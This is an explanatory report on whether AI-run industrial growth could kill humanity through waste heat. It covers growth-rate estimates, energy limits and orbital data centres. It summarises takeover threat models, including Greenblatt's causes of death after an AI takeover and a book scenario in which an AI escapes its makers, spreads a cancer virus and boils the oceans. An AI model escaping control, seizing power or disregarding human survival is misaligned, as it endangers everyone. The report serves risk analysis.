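# Human extinction as a side effect of AI industry

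## What does it mean for humans to die as a side effect of AI industry?

Side-effect extinction is the death of all humans from activity that has some purpose other than killing them. Some AI risk researchers worry that AI systems could build and run factories, power plants, mines and computers on a far larger scale than people ever have. Such industry would give off heat, change the air, cover land and perhaps block sunlight. If it grew large enough, people could no longer live on Earth.

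Humans have often killed other animals as a side effect of pursuing something else. A farmer who drains a marsh for its land also kills the frogs that live there. *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of horses. Their population fell steeply after the invention of the car, though nobody had set out to get rid of them, and those that remain exist because some people like having them around.

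Most of the discussion concerns misaligned superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work and pursues goals its makers did not intend. Such an AI may be indifferent to whether humans live, rather than hostile to them. Soares said in Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that if such AIs use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

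### Three causes of death after an AI takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted the ways people might die in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). By a takeover he means that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and do so without buying it from humans in deals that they then largely honour. He gives three causes of death:

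- Killing people helps the AIs to win power or to keep it.
- Industrial expansion kills people, perhaps because it boils the oceans, strips the living world for energy and material, or takes the planet itself apart.
- The AIs want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to death, such as rewriting their minds without consent.

Only industrial expansion leads to human extinction as a side effect. Greenblatt argues that even a very slight wish to keep humans alive might stop an AI's industry from killing them, because the AI would give up so little by sparing them. The same wish would do little to protect people whose deaths help the AI win a war or are its goal.

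The border between killing as a side effect and killing to keep power is blurry in places. Soares adds that an indifferent AI would also kill people to keep power, because those who built one superintelligence could build a rival. Greenblatt classes the killing of people who "mildly get in the way" as part of industrial expansion. A workable test is the purpose of the action. Deaths count as a side effect if an AI flattens a town to make room for a power plant, but not if it hunts down the townspeople because they sabotage the plant. Taking bodies apart for their carbon also counts, since the AI would just as readily take the same carbon from a tree.

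Greenblatt counts an outcome as "extinction" only if every human is dead within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. People who agreed to live on as computer copies of their brains do not count as dead. A catastrophe that left a few thousand survivors in shelters on a ruined Earth would not be extinction. His takeover condition is narrower than it needs to be, because factories heat the air regardless of who owns them. The same outcome could occur without a takeover in a multipolar world, where many AI systems or AI-run firms and states have power and none has overall control.

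### Power, waste heat and doubling

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, measured in watts (W). An electric kettle uses about 2,000 W, and a large power station supplies about a billion. Humanity uses about 20 trillion W (2×10^13 W). That is roughly 2,500 W per person, about as much as if everyone ran a kettle day and night.

Nearly all of this energy ends up as waste heat. A computer chip turns its electricity into heat almost at once, while a car's motion becomes heat a little later, through the brakes, the tyres and the air. More efficient machines do more work with each unit of energy, but they cannot destroy that energy, and in the long run the Earth can shed the heat only by radiating it to space.

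The Earth already has to radiate away the energy it absorbs from sunlight, which is about 238 W per square metre averaged over the whole globe and over day and night, or 1.2×10^17 W in all. The Sun's total output is about three billion times larger.

| Quantity | Power | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use | 2×10^13 W | 1 | 0 |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2×10^17 W | 6,000 | about 12.5 |
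| Output of the Sun | 3.8×10^26 W | 19 trillion | about 44 |

The two solar figures are consistent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares runs, notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the Earth catches about 4.5×10^-10 of the Sun's light. The Sun emits 3.8×10^26 W, so the Earth receives 1.7×10^17 W. Clouds, ice and other parts of the Earth reflect about 30% of that, which leaves 1.2×10^17 W.

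The last column of the table is surprising because growth by repeated doubling looks modest for most of its history. Doubling time is the time AI-run industry takes to double its output or its power use. Suppose a one-billion-watt power station supplies what is needed to build a second within a year, the two then build two more, and so on. After ten years there are 1,024 stations. After fifteen there are 32,768, which together produce more power than humanity uses today. After twenty-seven years their heat exceeds all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, though three years earlier they produced only an eighth as much.

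From here on, this report compares three growth paths that start at today's energy use of 2×10^13 W. The slow path grows 2% a year (doubling every 35 years), the middle path doubles every year, and the fast path doubles every month. If growth held steady and all the energy turned to heat on Earth, waste heat would match absorbed sunlight after about 440 years on the slow path, under 13 years on the middle path and under 13 months on the fast path (own estimate, from the figures in the table). It may not be possible for anything to grow that fast for that long.

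### Where the idea came from

The physical part of the idea is older than any serious worry about AI. The climatologist Mikhail Budyko pointed out in *The effect of solar radiation variations on the climate of the Earth* (1969) that all the energy people use turns into heat. He wrote that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, this heat would be comparable with the energy arriving from the Sun in less than two hundred years.

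He did not present this as a threat of extinction. He feared that ice would spread to the equator and perhaps exterminate the higher forms of life, and he thought heat from human energy use would prevent this and melt the polar ice instead. He also called his own model strongly schematised. Later researchers have calculated the heating more carefully, but he had already described the mechanism in 1969. Ordinary growth is enough to cause the heating if it continues, without any enemy or accident. Energy use has not grown on the schedule he projected. To match absorbed sunlight within two hundred years from now, it would have to rise by about 4.4% every year (own estimate), more than double the rate of the slow path.

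In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described replicators, devices small enough to build copies of themselves out of the materials around them. He warned that hardy ones could outcompete plants and bacteria and overrun the living world. In 2000, Robert Freitas studied the limits of this process and named it ecophagy, meaning the consumption of the living world by self-replicating machines. The machines would do this without any hostility toward living things.

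Yudkowsky tied this to the goals of an AI. In a remark that Soares quotes, he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Taken literally, the argument is weak, because all human bodies together make up less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass (own estimate, taking eight billion people at 50 kg each), and an AI short of atoms could find far more elsewhere. In Soares's stronger reading, a truly indifferent AI can use the living world as well as the rest of the solar system, and it will use anything worth the effort of collecting.

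Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that Soares's post had the wrong emphasis. He argued that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally. He thought climate damage from rapid industrialisation was more important and easier to believe than the capture of the Sun's light, and that the energy from burning the biosphere was negligible by comparison. Much like Budyko, he locates the danger in what industry gives off, and his argument does not depend on people being useful as raw material.

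The best-known depiction is the ending of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Soares in which an AI named Sable escapes its makers. The Spectator's reviewer describes tiny fusion generators that copy themselves every hour, crops failing under a sky dark with solar cells, and oceans boiling as the planet heats to temperatures only machines can withstand. The reviewer at the blog I'd Rather Be Writing stresses that humanity ends without a coordinated strike, as fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for people but still cool enough for factories.

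Yudkowsky and Soares are more guarded on the book's companion website. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they call the ending their best guess at what is physically possible and describe the exact technologies as speculative. Their list of those technologies includes "Boiling the oceans as coolant", with a reference to Freitas. The hourly copying and the multiplying plants come from the reviewers and do not appear on that page. The word "coolant" also suggests a slightly different picture, in which machines release their heat into seawater, as many power stations already do, until the sea boils.

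This scenario depends heavily on how fast machines can copy themselves. If a one-watt generator and all its descendants copied themselves every hour, and materials and fuel never ran short, after 57 hours their combined output would match the power Earth absorbs from sunlight (own estimate). In practice, materials and fuel would run short or at least arrive too slowly, so hourly doubling could describe the start of an expansion but hardly the whole of it.

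In the book's scenario, too, some of the harm is deliberate. According to the blog's summary, Sable engineers a virus that causes widespread cancer, and gains power by making people depend on its treatments. Yudkowsky and Soares also list botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest poisons known, among the technologies the chapter mentions, and discuss insect-sized drones as a way to deliver it. In the scenario, heat kills whoever is left.

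### The argument in four premises

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by a writer who agrees with about half of the book, counts three explicit premises in it. One is that a superintelligent AI will almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect. That packs several separate claims together, and a person can reasonably accept some and doubt others. Laid out singly, they are:

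1. AI-run industry grows very large.
2. Much of that growth reaches Earth.
3. It passes what humans can survive.
4. Nobody with power prevents it.

All four have to hold. The first three are questions of physics and engineering, which calculation can partly answer, while the fourth is about motives and coordination.

Industry can grow very large only if machines can build more machines quickly and somebody wants them to. Greenblatt allows that an AI might not be interested in expanding fast, or might dislike change. But he points out that if several AIs hold some power and a few of them want to expand, the expansion goes ahead unless the others coordinate with them or fight them.

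One objection to the claim about Earth is that nearly all the energy in the solar system is elsewhere. In a question session with the podcast *Bankless*, a listener asked Yudkowsky why the AI would not leave Earth and let people alone. He answered that it could if it wanted to, but that consuming what is readily accessible on Earth would give it a small head start in colonising the universe. Industry in space could also harm people on Earth. A Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, could catch so much sunlight that the Earth froze, even if there were no factories on Earth. The premise therefore covers growth that reaches Earth as well as growth that takes place there.

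Whether humanity survives the damage depends on the people best protected from it as well as on the average person. Conditions that killed nearly everyone might still leave people alive in sealed shelters with their own power and food. Greenblatt considers a case in which an AI boils the oceans but deliberately keeps some humans in such a shelter.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether anyone would prevent it. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at only about 15% even if misaligned AIs take over. But he thinks an AI's slight preference for sparing humans might not save them. The AI may be so impatient that even a short delay matters a lot to it. Rival AIs may be in an industrial race in which none can slow down without losing out. Or the AI may never act on the preference,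 as human organisations seldom act on their smallest priorities.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's caring about humans would protect them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they argue that an AI could care about people in many ways, few of which would leave them alive, free and unaltered. An AI that liked humans might well want to change them first. They also doubt that being useful would protect humans. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* they write that an AI that valued symmetry or truth could rearrange a human's atoms into something that served its purpose better. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence might not spare humans even if doing so took very little of its resources. He compares it to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion but does not send strangers $77. Leaving a gap in its solar collectors for the Earth's sunlight would take about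 the same proportion of a superintelligence's energy.

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so both sides are reasoning from analogy, with little evidence to check their claims against. Christiano's reply to Soares has the advantage that it depends on fewer assumptions about AI psychology. He thought AIs' indifference to humans was a possible cause of human extinction, but a less likely one than conflict among powerful AIs. A head start of a few days gains the AIs as a group almost nothing, but it can win one of them a much larger share of all resources. An AI competing for that share may wreck the human habitat even if it would otherwise have preferred not to.

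## How fast could AI-run industry grow?

On the slow path, dangerous heating is centuries away, so heat from industry threatens people alive today only if AI makes industry grow much faster than it does now.

### When machines build the machines

A firm that doubles its lathes today also needs roughly twice as many people to run them, and workers take about twenty years to raise and train. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have no one to run them. If robots and computers could do all the work, factories could make their own workforce. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* finds the same effect behind fast growth in a range of standard economic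 models, where AI labour can accumulate in a way that human labour cannot.

A simple model shows how quickly such a loop could run. Let K be the stock of factories, power plants, robots and computers. In a year, each unit of K produces *a* units of new equipment or other goods. The owners reinvest a share *s* of this output, while a fraction *d* of the stock wears out. The stock then changes at the rate

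dK/dt = (sa − d) K

This is exponential growth at the rate g = sa − d, with a doubling time of about 0.69/g.

Suppose a robot-run industrial complex worth $100 billion produces $80 billion of equipment a year and loses $10 billion a year to wear. If the owners reinvest everything, the growth rate g is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per year, and the complex doubles in just under a year. If they reinvest only half, g falls to 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and doubling takes 2.3 years.

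New factories also take time to build. If equipment starts work only after a delay L, this year's additions come from the smaller stock that existed earlier, and the growth rate satisfies g = sa·e^(−gL) − d. With full reinvestment and a delay of six months, the complex doubles in 16 months. Binder uses a similar model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, to show that delays matter more as growth speeds up. If every machine in the complex became ten times as productive, growth would speed up less than fivefold, to a doubling every three and a half months (own estimate), because each new factory would still take six months to open.

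### Estimates from existing factories

Much therefore depends on *a*, the amount a stock of equipment can produce in a year. Binder worked out its equivalent for the United States from input-output tables, which are government accounts of what each industry buys from the others. His calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers 398 industries and assumes that machines do all the work but production methods otherwise stay the same. With free labour and full reinvestment, the economy could double in 1.1 years. Paying for robots and computers adds only about a month to the doubling time.

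Binder then allows for poorer ores, construction delays and a power grid without fossil fuels, and assumes that plants run around the clock except for realistic maintenance pauses. With these changes, the doubling time is 1.2 years, or 2.2 years if the owners consume as much as is optimal in a standard economic model of saving.

No existing economy could start at that pace. The fastest-growing economy in Binder's model devotes 17% of its output to machinery, against about 1% in the United States today, and shifting resources takes time. He estimates that electricity generation would need about four years to double and another two to double again. A forum user who shared Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. That seems fair, because a maximum growth rate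 describes what happens if those who control the output want growth above almost everything else.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reach a similar figure by two rougher methods. Their note comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce value equal to that capital. They think good AI management could shorten this to a year or less.

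Their other estimate starts from a single humanoid robot. If it cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would require building new factories in weeks, and after allowing for this they again estimate about a year. The estimate is imprecise. Their main text gives a year for the first doubling, but the supporting appendix concludes with "a few years", and they call the work a rough research note.

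Davidson and Hadshar expect the expansion to pass through three stages:

- AI directs human workers. Better-instructed workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold.
- Robot factories build more robot factories, with a first doubling in about a year.
- Machines build things at the scale of atoms, and the doubling time falls to days or weeks.

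The tenfold gain from AI directing human workers would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Tenfold also looks like a high estimate, since ten times the output would need far more material and power as well as better management.

Economists who start from growth theory get somewhat slower rates. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, and weighs nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks. If the economy now grows 3% a year, growth ten times faster would be 30%, or a doubling every 2.6 years (own estimate). *GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research institute Epoch AI, links the computing power behind AI to the share of tasks AI can do, and so to economic growth. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, the simulation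 produces very large gains over roughly a decade, even though some tasks hold up others. But it lets software replace human labour in every task without any robots, which Epoch AI acknowledges is unrealistic. Binder's tables count the machines, so they are a better guide to how fast factories could grow.

Engineers have studied self-replication in most detail for the Moon, where spare parts are hard to get. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), based on a 1980 summer study, includes a lunar factory that would build copies of itself. Freitas (1981) describes how it would grow from a "seed" of 100 tons. In the lunar industry modelled in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016), each set of machines makes two or fewer new sets a year. According to *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), a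 factory that doubles in under a year can become a large colony within two decades. Twenty yearly doublings would multiply it a millionfold (own estimate).

The main difficulty is closure, the share of its own parts that a factory can make. At 80% closure, a fifth of each new factory's mass would still have to come from Earth, as *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) explains, and a factory that made everything, which nobody has built, would be heavier and more complicated. The NASA study concluded that the idea needed significant new technology, according to *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024), which argues that much of that technology gap has since closed. The problem is easier on Earth because the world economy already makes every part it uses, though it cannot yet do so without people.

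### From years to weeks

Binder's figures so far are for unchanged production methods. If industry switched to whichever existing or historical methods best suit cheap robot labour, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Part of the gain comes from dropping offices and other things that only human workers need. Building cheaper machines that wear out sooner also helps, because a machine designed to last thirty years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year.

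Machines also tend to get cheaper as people make more of them. Based on past learning curves, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings, industry would grow a thousandfold in about 5.4 years instead of ten (own estimate). The same pattern would produce infinite growth within six years, so it must stop before then.

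Davidson and Hadshar extend their curve to 10^14 robots, a billion times the number of humanoids made so far. At that scale, their middle case gives a doubling time of a few hours. They warn that one kind of equipment with a worse learning curve could hold back all the rest.

They therefore look to living things for a more plausible limit. Some bacteria double in hours. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. This shows that matter can copy itself very quickly, complete with senses, muscles and a control system, but it does not show that an industrial economy can. A laboratory fly grows on food prepared by someone else and makes only more flies, while an economy has to smelt metal, etch chips and string power lines. Binder makes a similar point in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, noting that some algae double every couple of hours but cannot generate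 electricity, hold up large structures or move energy over long distances.

His alternative limit is energy payback time, the time a power source needs to generate as much energy as it took to build. An economy cannot keep growing faster than its power supply can produce the energy needed to build more power sources. With present methods, the payback time for solar power is about 1.6 years, which rules out a doubling time shorter than about 13 months (own estimate from Binder's figure).

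Binder then designs a solar power system almost solely for fast growth. Its panels resemble plastic film, rolled out over the ground and stapled down, and they last only a year. In about ten days, the system generates as much energy as it took to build, including its batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. After accounting for the factories that make the system and the delays between steps, he estimates that the energy supply could double every ten days to a month.

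That is a long way from a working power grid. The panels need a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at large scale. The batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but tests have run for only hundreds of hours. The calculation also covers only energy. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains, could be harder to multiply.

### What could hold growth back

AI industry would start from a small base. Data centres of all kinds used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 billion watts, or about 0.3% of world energy use. Even so, power is short in places, and some developers wait years for a grid connection. An AI industry that started with only the power these data centres used would need eight or nine doublings to reach today's world energy use (own estimate), though it could skip most of them by taking over or buying existing plants.

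*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid production is doubling every six months, but most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which already do useful work in factories, takes about eight years to double.

Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if demand for humanoid robots suddenly soared at the end of 2027. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The tightest constraint is the supply of reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to move a limb. Current production of suitable reducers would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if none went to other uses. A new factory takes six to nine months to build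 in China if funding is unlimited, and usually two years or more in the West. Even in the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. These estimates assume that people run the factories, so they are a guide to the early years, before robots do much of the building.

Shortages of ore would probably slow growth only a little. Mining is about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so even a large rise in its cost would have a small effect. Cheap oil, however, would run out once the economy had grown several times over. Some rarer elements could also run short. Binder's fast-growing solar power system would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 trillion watts, five times today's energy use. Seawater could supply iodine, though, and other designs might avoid caesium.

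Land is a firmer limit. Covering all of it with Binder's panels would yield about 6×10^15 W, 300 times today's energy use. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the ceiling for solar power on Earth ten times higher, at about 3,000 times today's energy capture. Reaching that ceiling would take half of the sunlight the Earth absorbs (own estimate), so Binder's figure is more plausible. If he is right, a thousandfold increase would need panels at sea, nuclear power or collectors in space.

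Some tasks may resist automation. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, the people freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That would be an enormous economic expansion, but it is only a little over four doublings, and if energy use rose in step it would reach just 0.3% of absorbed sunlight (own estimate). The last few per cent of tasks therefore matter much more for extinction than for economic growth. Binder expects AI to master them before labour runs short, which is plausible but not based on data.

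Binder's readers pressed him hardest on chips as a bottleneck. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one doubted that extra spending could make up for the long lead times of such a complicated industry. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, but conceded that he had not looked into it in detail. Even if chips are a small share of spending, a shortage could still limit growth if nothing else can replace them.

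Another reader asked who would buy a new car every other day. Consumer demand might well limit growth while humans remain in charge. A commenter replied that the owners of AI could instead compete in an arms race, which has no natural point at which everyone has enough. If AIs were in control, growth would not depend on human customers.

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that physical constraints rule out explosive growth. Greater efficiency leads to greater use, so energy consumption keeps rising, and faster product cycles use up more material. The argument gives good reason to doubt that growth could continue indefinitely, but little reason to expect it to stop at a level safe for people, who tolerate much less heat than many machines do.

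### Three growth paths

The three growth paths leave out these complications and use a constant doubling time. The dates below are this report's estimates and assume a start in October 2026.

| Path | Doubling time | 1,000 times today's energy use (10 doublings) | Equal to absorbed sunlight (about 12.5 doublings) | Equal to the Sun's output (about 44 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 35 years | about 2375 | about 2465 | about 3570 |
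| Middle | 1 year | late 2036 | 2039 | late 2070 |
| Fast | 1 month | August 2027 | late 2027 | mid-2030 |

These paths are illustrations, not forecasts. AI does not run the world's industry today, and each year until it does would delay the middle and fast dates by a year. Real growth would also be less steady.

The slow path is ordinary growth continued for centuries. The middle path is close to what Binder, Davidson and Hadshar estimate for a fully automated economy with roughly today's technology, once its growth is under way. In Binder's slower start, the first two doublings of electricity take six years. With that start, a thousandfold increase would come about 14 years after full automation if each later doubling took one year, or nearly 24 years after if each took 2.2 years, the figure that allows for consumption (own estimates). The fast path needs technology that nobody has built,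 and its monthly doubling is at the slow end of the range Binder calculates for his stripped-down solar system.

The last column requires far more than the other two, because industry would have to move into space to collect the Sun's whole output, and would probably have to take apart a planet such as Mercury for material. Moving material between worlds might then take much of the time, which a constant doubling time doesn't account for.

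## Why would the expansion happen on Earth rather than in space?

Growth to the scale of the Sun's output has to end up in space, because waste heat on Earth would match absorbed sunlight after only 12 or 13 of the 44 doublings needed. But whether people survive may already be settled during the first dozen doublings, which could happen on Earth. Many people object that an AI seeking energy and matter would go where they are plentiful and leave Earth alone, since Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light and the other planets together outweigh it more than 400 times. Those figures help explain where growth would end up, but they don't show that its first stages would happen there too.

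Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would take anything worth the effort of collecting. This explains why it might use Earth as well as everything else, but not why it would use Earth first.

### Launch energy and launch capacity

Energy is a weak barrier to leaving. Ignoring air resistance, an object needs a speed *v* of about 11,200 metres per second to escape Earth's gravity, so each kilogram needs a kinetic energy of

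½v² = ½ × (11,200)² ≈ 6×10^7 J

A 2,000-watt kettle uses that much in under nine hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost less than two dollars.

Rockets need far more energy than the minimum for leaving Earth, because they burn most of their fuel to lift the rest of it. SpaceX designed the current version of Starship, its large reusable rocket, to carry 100 tonnes to orbit. If each flight burns about 1,100 tonnes of methane, it uses 5.5×10^8 J per kilogram of cargo, around nine times that minimum, even though the cargo only reaches low orbit (own estimate).

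Even so, a satellite could generate that energy fairly quickly. According to Eka (2026), in *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, SpaceX wants to add 100 billion watts of AI computing in orbit every year, which would mean launching about a million tonnes a year. That is 100 W per kilogram. Each kilogram of satellite would generate the theoretical minimum energy for its escape in a week, and the energy the rocket actually used in about two months (own estimates, excluding the energy needed to build the satellite).

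Launch capacity is a much stronger barrier. The world launches about 3,000 tonnes a year, according to Eka. SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total by the end of March 2026, according to its share-offering document, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That is roughly the weight of the ironwork in the Eiffel Tower. If humanity put 1% of its energy use into Starship flights, it could lift about 11 million tonnes a year, almost 4,000 times as much as it does now (own estimate). It has the energy to do this, but it lacks the rockets and launch pads, and the factories to make that much cargo.

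### Earth's head start

An AI starting an industrial expansion on Earth could use power stations, mines, ports and chip plants that are already running, and people could do the work that robots could not yet do. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that data centres on Earth depend on grid power, active cooling, dense networks and human maintenance. In orbit or on the Moon, an AI would have to bring each of these or find a substitute.

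This head start is about 21 doublings. At 100 W per kilogram, an industry in space that used as much energy as humanity does today would weigh 200 million tonnes, while the lunar factory that Freitas described would grow from a seed of 100 tons. If the seed and Earth's industry both doubled every year from the same day, then by the time waste heat on Earth matched absorbed sunlight, the lunar industry would be using about 60 billion watts, roughly what the world's data centres use now (own estimate).

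A larger seed would narrow the gap. One of a million tonnes would be less than eight doublings behind, but Earth's factories would have to build and launch it first. Nobody has tried to expand industry in space, so its doubling time is uncertain. It could be shorter than on Earth, because industry there would have constant sunlight and plenty of room, or longer, because it would have no spare parts nearby.

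An AI in a hurry would probably expand both on Earth and in space. A seed of 100 tons, or even 100,000, would take very little of an expanding industry's resources, so the AI could send one to space early and keep building on Earth.

### Heat as a reason to leave

Early in the expansion, machines would be easier to cool on Earth than in space. A data centre on the ground passes its heat to air or water, while a satellite can only radiate it away. *Data Centers in Space* (2026), an assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, describes cooling for large data centres in orbit as unproven.

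Waste heat becomes a problem later on Earth, but it then affects the whole planet. Air and water only move heat around, and the planet can shed more of it only by getting warmer. Industry in space can add radiators as it grows, and it also gets more sunlight. SpaceX claims that solar arrays in space generate more than five times as much energy per unit of area as those on the ground. Growth beyond a certain size therefore has to happen off Earth.

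Hot surroundings also make computing less efficient. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, takes a minimum amount of energy. Before the erasure the memory could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. This lowers its entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in, by *k* ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the computer has to release at least a matching amount of heat into its surroundings:

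E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 J per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin, measured from absolute zero. At 15 °C (288 K) the limit is 2.8×10^-21 J per bit. At 100 °C (373 K) it is 3.6×10^-21 J, or 30% more.

A 30% penalty would give an AI little reason to leave Earth. An industry that doubled every year would make up for it in less than five months (own estimate). Today's computers are also far from the Landauer limit. An AI chip that draws 700 W and does 10^15 operations a second uses about 250 million times the Landauer minimum for one bit on each operation (own estimate). Each operation involves many bits, so the real gap is smaller but still very large. Heat affects today's chips mainly by making them leak more current and wear out sooner.

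The cold of space doesn't offer an easy gain either. Cooling a computer from 300 K to 30 K would cut the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, tenfold. But the heat a surface radiates falls with the fourth power of its temperature, so each square metre of radiator would shed 10,000 times less. A computer working at the limit would therefore need 1,000 times the radiator area to erase bits at the same rate (own estimate).

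Machines in orbit may therefore run hot. Each of SpaceX's planned satellites would generate up to 250,000 W and have a 110-square-metre array of double-sided radiators, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. To radiate all that power, both faces would have to be at about 100 °C (own estimate, treating them as perfect radiators facing empty space).

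Rising heat would become deadly to people some time before it gave machines a reason to leave Earth. People cannot live for long in humid air much above 35 °C, because sweat no longer cools them, but many chips can run at close to 100 °C. If the air outdoors reached 60 °C, unprotected people would die, while those chips would still be about 40 degrees hotter than the air and could lose heat to it. Present batteries would age quickly at that temperature, and some plastics and lubricants would need replacing, but a capable AI could probably solve those design problems.

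### Plans for data centres in orbit

Companies are already planning to move some computing into space. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved SpaceX's application to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, a project named Starmind. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed the application, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The space company Blue Origin is waiting for a decision on a similar application, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). GAO lists other projects in China, the European Union and Japan.

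SpaceX expects to begin launching the satellites as early as 2028, but the licence allows much more time. The deadlines below come from IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). The last two columns are this report's estimates and assume 250,000 W per satellite.

| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites in operation | Peak power | Share of today's world energy use |
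|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | 2.5×10^5 W | about one part in 80 million |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 2.5×10^10 W | 0.1% |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 1.25×10^11 W | 0.6% |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 2.5×10^11 W | 1.3% |

The full constellation would have more than four times the power that all data centres use today, but this would still be very small compared with world energy use.

Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) make a more detailed case on cost in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a paper from Google's Suncatcher research project. They propose clusters of satellites that carry Google's AI chips and fly a few hundred metres apart, so that laser links can carry enough data between them. They calculate from SpaceX's past prices that the launch price per kilogram falls by about 20% each time the total mass launched doubles. If that continues, which would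 take about 180 Starship flights a year, the price could drop below $200 per kilogram by about 2035, compared with about $2,700 for the first Falcon 9 in 2010.

At $200 a kilogram, launch would cost between $810 and $7,500 a year for each kilowatt of satellite power, depending on the satellite's design. American data centres pay roughly $570 to $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity. The designs with the lowest launch costs could therefore compete, but this comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say it is not a full economic analysis.

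They also fired a proton beam at one of the chips to imitate radiation in orbit. Its memory, the most sensitive part, began to show errors at nearly three times the dose expected over a five-year mission. That is encouraging for running finished AI models, though they want more study of how radiation would affect training. Repair looks like a harder problem. The Next Web points out that operators on the ground continuously swap out old chips, while every replacement in orbit needs a launch or a robotic servicing mission.

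Independent assessments are more doubtful about the timing. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says its goal needs thousands of launches a year, but regulators have cleared only about 145 Starship launches a year, and by December 2026 the rocket had reached orbit twice. At 100 tonnes each, 145 launches would add about 1.5 billion watts of computing a year, less than 3% of what data centres on the ground use now (own estimate). Canales used to work at Viasat, so he is not neutral, but GAO has no such connection and also finds that nobody has shown large orbital data centres to be workable. SpaceX warned investors that such centres might never be commercially viable (Reuters, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, 2026). Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence of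 what SpaceX expects.

These timetables assume an industry run by people. Cheap robot labour could shorten them a lot, since the main obstacles are launch rates, cost and repair, but the first satellites would still come from factories on Earth. Low orbit also has limited room. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the band with near-constant sunlight could hold terawatts of computing, and humanity already uses 20 terawatts of power.

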